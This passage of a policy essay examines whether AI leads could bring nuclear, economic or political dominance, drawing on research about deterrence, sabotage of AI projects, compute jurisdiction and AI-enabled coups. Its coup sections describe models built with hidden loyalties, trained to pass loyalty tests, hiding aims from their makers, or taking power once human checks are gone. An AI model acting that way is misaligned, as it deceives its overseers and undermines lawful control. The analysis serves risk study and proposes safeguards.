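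Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. At ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's, but a lead of one year would not. An attack on a nuclear power would also have much less room for error than the coalition had, because a surviving nuclear weapon could destroy an American city, which no Iraqi tank could do.

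Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may pick up a submarine's wake. But each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at once.

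*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

π is the chance that the strike destroys the whole arsenal, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical rival with ten submarines at sea. It treats the destruction of each submarine as independent of the others and leaves out I, which would be small next to D.

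| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Gain needed, as a multiple of the damage from failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine would still have a 40% chance of missing at least one. If AI raised the 95% to 99.9%, a strike would be tempting even when the attacker had much less to gain, so AI could undermine deterrence without any new kind of weapon. But the attacker would have to know that its chance was 99.9% and not 95%, and it couldn't test the attack in advance. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

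World domination would require disarming every nuclear rival. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. An attacker with a 90% chance of disarming Russia and an independent 90% chance of disarming China would have an 81% chance of disarming both.

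Russia and China move missiles around on trucks called *mobile launchers*. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because intelligence agencies have many pictures of them and more satellite data than their analysts can examine. Defenders could respond by building decoys, covering roads with netting or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI. The RAND scholar Edward Geist argues that AI will actually help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which fills the battlefield with deception.

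*Missile defence* would have to stop whatever survived the first strike. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles. At that rate, about ten of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still get through. Winter-Levy adds that defending a continent from long-range missiles is much harder than defending a small country from shorter-range ones. He says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

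*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to overcoming a rival's nuclear deterrent is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to match the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford satellites that watch the whole ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

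A tenfold cut may not be enough, because it would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the defender would probably need several interceptors for each missile and more for the decoys. In Pimpale's own example of a reversal, an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. He supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, engineering and administration make up 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and manufacturing costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects manufacturing to get cheaper too, because intellectual work also accounts for much of the price of parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

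*Command systems* may be the easiest target for AI, because an attacker could reach them with a cyberattack. If a government can't send a launch order, its missiles are useless. But the American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might give an attacker time to carry out the rest of a first strike. It might not prevent retaliation, even if it cut off the government completely. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

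Specialists also disagree about how much damage would deter an attacker. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is therefore worth a great deal. If the governments are right, AI would make a nuclear threat from the leading country more credible well before it could guarantee a strike that destroyed every enemy weapon. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield warheads could also cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would make political leaders less reluctant to use them.

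The outcome may depend on whether AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. Navies replace submarines slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and Generous and colleagues think it might be impossible to stay ahead of AI-driven threats on such a schedule. Defenders can deploy decoys and netting much faster. The attacker also needs time to build satellites and interceptors, train its forces and persuade its leaders. Rivals could see new satellites and respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how the leading country analyses intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks that could create a dangerous period.

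Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single improvement in AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. They suggest that, on a numbered scale of AI capability, an actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. On this view, a country only a few months behind would probably keep its deterrent. They also warn that an AI lead could cause a nuclear war even if it did not make a first strike possible. A government that merely believes a rival can find its weapons has a reason to put them on higher alert and to react to ambiguous warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that governments with less time to decide might delegate launch decisions to AI.

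### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A nuclear power that feared losing its deterrent could try to stop the leader's AI project first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI will face sabotage by its rivals. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none should make the attempt.

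Rivals could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists corrupting the models and attacking the chip supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt and that burying data centres to protect them is impractical. They believe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

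Sabotage needs far less compute than dominance. A state could need half of the world's compute to rule out a rival's dominance by owning chips, but it needs almost none if it can hit data centres and power stations with missiles. A temporary delay can be enough. If the leader is four months ahead of its nearest competitor, an attack that delays it by four months erases the lead.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project takes more compute with cyberattacks than with missiles. A frontier project could set thousands of AI agents to fixing its security flaws, and a country without good models might not be able to hack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if frontier projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of bombing them. A country that carried out the threat would be firing missiles at the territory of a nuclear power, possibly because it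 was mistaken about what was happening inside a building.

States seem likely to misjudge their rivals' AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss the advance that lets its rival become dominant, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack. Satellites can see data centres, but the number of chips in them probably doesn't show how close a project is to that advance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that nobody has defined clear limits that states could monitor, and that sabotage may not reliably prevent progress. During the Cold War, each side at least knew what to look for, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else for long.

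Better software would make projects easier to hide. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100e today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A government could put that many chips in an ordinary-looking building or spread them over several. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to slow AI down for a while but not to stop it permanently. But a small hidden project would be slow. The AI Futures Project estimates more than a decade for China's hidden chips, assuming that everyone else holds back. If they didn't, a secret project would have even more trouble gaining a lead.

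Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the whole comparison with nuclear deterrence, and Wildeford gives their case against relying on it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that states will want to sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Russia, for example, would not feel safe just because the United States promised to use superintelligence peacefully. This is a good argument that states will have a motive to attack, but it doesn't show how they would decide when to do it.

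Timing is a problem even for a state willing to act. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early, because a leader with a large lead will already have trained the models it needs. But the evidence of danger is weakest early on, when the leader can plausibly claim to be running a normal business. A state that waited for proof might have only its nuclear weapons left to rely on, and the leader's AI might be about to neutralise those.

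Two RAND projects suggest ways to depend less on acting at the right moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that the United States and China restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient rather than threaten preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops them first. A country with a small share of compute could follow much of this advice by protecting its command systems, hiding its launchers better and keeping more of its submarines at sea.

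## Law, consent and control of the machines

An actor that owned 60% of the world's AI chips could still lose the use of them because a foreign government intervened, or because a court, a regulator or its own engineers refused to cooperate. Every data centre is on some state's territory, usually draws power from someone else's grid and needs staff to run it. Compute therefore gives an actor power only as long as enough other people supply it, permit its use and follow orders. This is the political reason to doubt that a majority of compute is enough for dominance.

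### Who has the majority

No company has a majority of the world's AI compute. Google comes closest and owns about a quarter of the chips. An owner can decide what its machines do, but it relies on a state's courts and police to enforce that right, and a company seeking dominance would have to dominate that state too.

Companies that rent compute have less control over it than companies that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A renter chooses which models to run, but the provider can switch off the machines. Even if OpenAI used more than half of the world's compute, it would still depend on providers that include some of its main competitors.

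Only the US government has a majority of the world's AI compute today, and only in the sense of jurisdiction, the legal authority to make rules for a place or a company. The five hyperscalers that own 71% of the world's compute are all American, and most of the chips are in the United States. Jurisdiction over a company can conflict with jurisdiction over a place. If an American company ran a data centre in Malaysia, Washington could give orders to the company, but Malaysia would control the site and its electricity supply.

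Jurisdiction over compute gives a government much less power than control of it. The American government can tax data centres, inspect them or forbid exports of chips, but it can't put Google's machines to work on a project of its choice without a law or emergency powers. Even then, it would need the help of Google's engineers. Soldiers could seize the chips, but perhaps not the passwords, the models or the people who know how to run them. So although the United States has jurisdiction over most of the world's compute, nobody can direct all of that compute.

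### The Texas pause

In 2026 Texas showed how quickly a government can hold up new compute. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres trying to connect to the state's grid. The same day, the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 75 megawatts would run about 69,000 H100e. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

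These orders followed opposition from Texans in both parties, who feared that data centres would destabilise the grid, pollute the air and use up scarce water, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The orders had nothing to do with AI dominance. The environmental regulator had started issuing permits again by 16 November. One went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Environmental permits don't cover grid connections, though, and on 28 November there was still no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving those.

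Nobody can say how much compute the pause has delayed, because many of the projects were unlikely to go ahead anyway. In June, the chair of Texas's utility commission said that much of the demand would never arrive. In August, developers in ERCOT's queue were requesting more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand. By September, ERCOT had put 362 projects, totalling about 194 gigawatts, in its top two tiers and excluded another 373 from its first group study. The pause also didn't affect data centres that were already running, so it could stop an actor's share of compute from growing but couldn't reduce the compute the actor already had.

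Abbott's orders worked only as far as officials carried them out. In October, campaigners noticed that the environmental regulator was still approving some construction permits for data centres. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers wrote stricter rules. Elections involve many issues, so the result doesn't prove that Texans voted against data centres, but companies planning to build there will have to deal with a less friendly governor once she takes office in January.

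Export controls let a government limit compute outside its own territory without owning any chips itself. Some restricted chips still reach China despite the American controls, but the controls make them scarcer and more expensive there.

A company that tried to build a majority of the world's AI compute would need permission from many governments, any of which could slow it down. A national government seeking dominance would have an easier time because it could change or waive many of the rules in its own country.

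### Why people obey

Abbott didn't own the machines that ERCOT kept waiting. ERCOT's staff presumably followed his order because they expected other officials, the courts and if necessary the police to back it. Here, a ruler has legitimacy when people expect each other to obey. The word usually means a right to rule, and people are more likely to expect obedience to someone whose right to rule is widely accepted.

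Coups test this idea well, because plotters have only a few hours to change whom people expect each other to obey. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side. Soldiers want above all to avoid a civil war, so plotters win by convincing each unit that all the others will go along.

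This is why coup plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh explained in an interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), that a broadcast works because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too. That year, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to abandon the government, partly through Twitter. An officer who saw the message couldn't tell how many of his colleagues had seen it. Guaidó also appeared in front of low-ranking soldiers rather than beside a general, and the uprising failed.

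A little arithmetic shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose a soldier must either resist the plotters or go along with them, and he thinks the chance that they will win is p. Ending up on the losing side would cost him L, which might mean prison. Going along with people who have no right to rule would cost him d, whatever the outcome, because he would be ashamed of it. He goes along when

p > ½(1 + d/L)

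If he doesn't care who governs, d is zero and he joins the plotters if he thinks they will probably win. If d is half of L, he has to be more than 75% sure they will win. If d is as large as L, he won't join them however likely they are to win. A democracy is therefore safest when its soldiers would hate to break the law, which raises d, and when they all know this about each other, which keeps p low.

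Singh's account also explains how a minority can win. In Filan's podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson agrees that a third of an army would lose to the other two thirds if they all knew they were on the same side. But a tenth of an army might win if it seized the main buildings, silenced the commanders and announced that everyone supported it. This is another case of rivals failing to act together. The other soldiers might dislike the new leader, but they couldn't safely ask each other, so they wouldn't know that they agreed.

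Coups have been very rare in established democracies, so this evidence comes mostly from countries with weaker institutions. Davidson thinks executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, are now a more realistic danger in democracies. He gives Venezuela as the clearest example and Hungary as a recent case of a country moving in that direction.

### When machines replace people who might refuse

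Every coup plotter so far has needed the help of people who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. A robot soldier would not fear prison, and it would have no scruples about breaking the law unless its designers built them in. Whoever controlled its instructions wouldn't need to convince it that the coup would succeed.

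"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that are openly loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the government buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to out-plan, out-argue or hack everyone who opposed them.

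Davidson thinks the open route could work by itself. In his example, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president insists that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, just as weapons have never checked whether an order was legal. He has enough support to push this through over objections. After that he can ignore courts and protesters more and more openly, because the robots will clear the streets if he orders it. Davidson believes this would go against the intent of the US constitution, but isn't confident that the text forbids it.

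A company would find it harder, since few people would accept weapons that openly obeyed their manufacturer. Companies have occasionally been behind coups, usually rich American firms operating in poor countries, but Davidson doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has seized power with its own weapons. To do so, a manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons and would have to conspire with other manufacturers. He thinks AI could change both conditions, because autonomous weapons don't need soldiers and one company might end up supplying the AI that designs and runs most of them.

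None of this requires a large share of the world's compute. Davidson thinks a plot could succeed if 10% of the armed forces were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. A president could use chips that the army had already bought. A faction that took over the American government would then gain authority over most of the world's AI chips. It would still face nuclear powers and foreign suppliers, but it might be more willing than an elected government to cut off trade in order to outgrow the rest of the world.

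### Obstacles for the plotters

The argument assumes AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials. Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is one researcher's judgement about an event that has never happened. He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics, because nobody can quickly check whether a political plan works.

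An AI company that built hidden loyalties into its models might be found out. It would have to delete its training records, deceive its own staff and hope that nobody invented a better test while copies of the model still existed. The armed forces already check their equipment for tampering by foreign spies, and similar checks might reveal a company's tampering. They would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems from different sources, rather than copies of one model. Davidson accepts that making all of these secretly controllable might be impossible, and that the plotters might not know until late whether they had succeeded. A president who demands loyalty openly avoids this problem, so the technical obstacles protect a country from its companies much better than from its head of state.

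Opponents of a coup could also use AI, which would help against plotters whose only advantage was a slightly better model. It would help less once the government had installed its own software in the army's robots, because opponents with equally good AI could not put it in control of those machines. Some of the people who buy or install the software might refuse to do so or sabotage it, but by then there might be few of them left.

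Plotters would also have to trust their AI. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else, the model might be hiding something from the company too. Filan suggests that the head of an AI company, who presumably has a comfortable life, wouldn't risk even a 5% chance of handing power to a machine. Davidson replies that a company already willing to sell the model widely must have accepted most of that risk. He concedes that a plotter would want to spread the model through the armed forces faster than usual, which would give a company worried about its AI a reason to hold back. A comment under a post about *AI-enabled coups* points out that an attempt could make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power, since the plotter would have few humans left to check them. This should worry a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the country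 would lose its government whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write rules against helping anyone seize power, test their models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their best systems. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. In the interview, Davidson adds that AI companies should keep the staff who shape a model's values away from the code that tests it, because otherwise the same people could plant a hidden loyalty and teach the model to pass the test.

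Buying an army's robots from several suppliers gives limited protection against a coup. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the robots, one of them could still control far more than the 10% that Davidson thinks is enough. The other three quarters would prevent a coup only if they were set up to resist it, and a robot that does nothing when it is unsure who is in charge helps whoever moves first. But a robot that resists needs some way to decide which side is lawful, and a mistake could start the fighting that the soldiers Singh describes are anxious to avoid. Keeping human soldiers in enough positions to refuse would avoid this problem but make the army slower.

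The proposals also rely on a government that wants to limit itself. Davidson thinks there is a very large risk that leaders in China and Russia will use AI to make their power permanent, because they already control so much. AI companies could refuse to sell to such governments, or sell them only systems that won't help concentrate power. He worries that this would only delay the problem until China built its own systems and sold them to other autocracies.

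### Which way legitimacy cuts

Legitimacy mostly works against a company, because its customers don't expect each other to obey it and soldiers don't take orders from its chief executive. If it tried to use a majority of the world's compute against the state, a court order could turn its landlords, power suppliers and much of its staff against it within days. A government's support would help, but that government could then demand control of the machines.

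A government's legitimacy helps it at home, where it can order data centres to connect or wait and people will usually comply without any show of force. It loses this advantage abroad, since foreigners have no habit of obeying it and may be proud of refusing. To dominate other countries, it would have to rely on force or payment instead. An elected government can also be voted out before it benefits from its lead in compute.

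A faction within a government is weakest if it has to persuade everyone that power has changed hands. It is much stronger if its leader already holds the highest office, because his orders look ordinary until it is too late to object. AI that replaces soldiers and officials would help any faction, since it would have to convince fewer people. But the AI would have to replace many other people too. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that controlled the army but became so unpopular, and ran the country so badly, that it handed power back. The country couldn't function without everyone else's cooperation.
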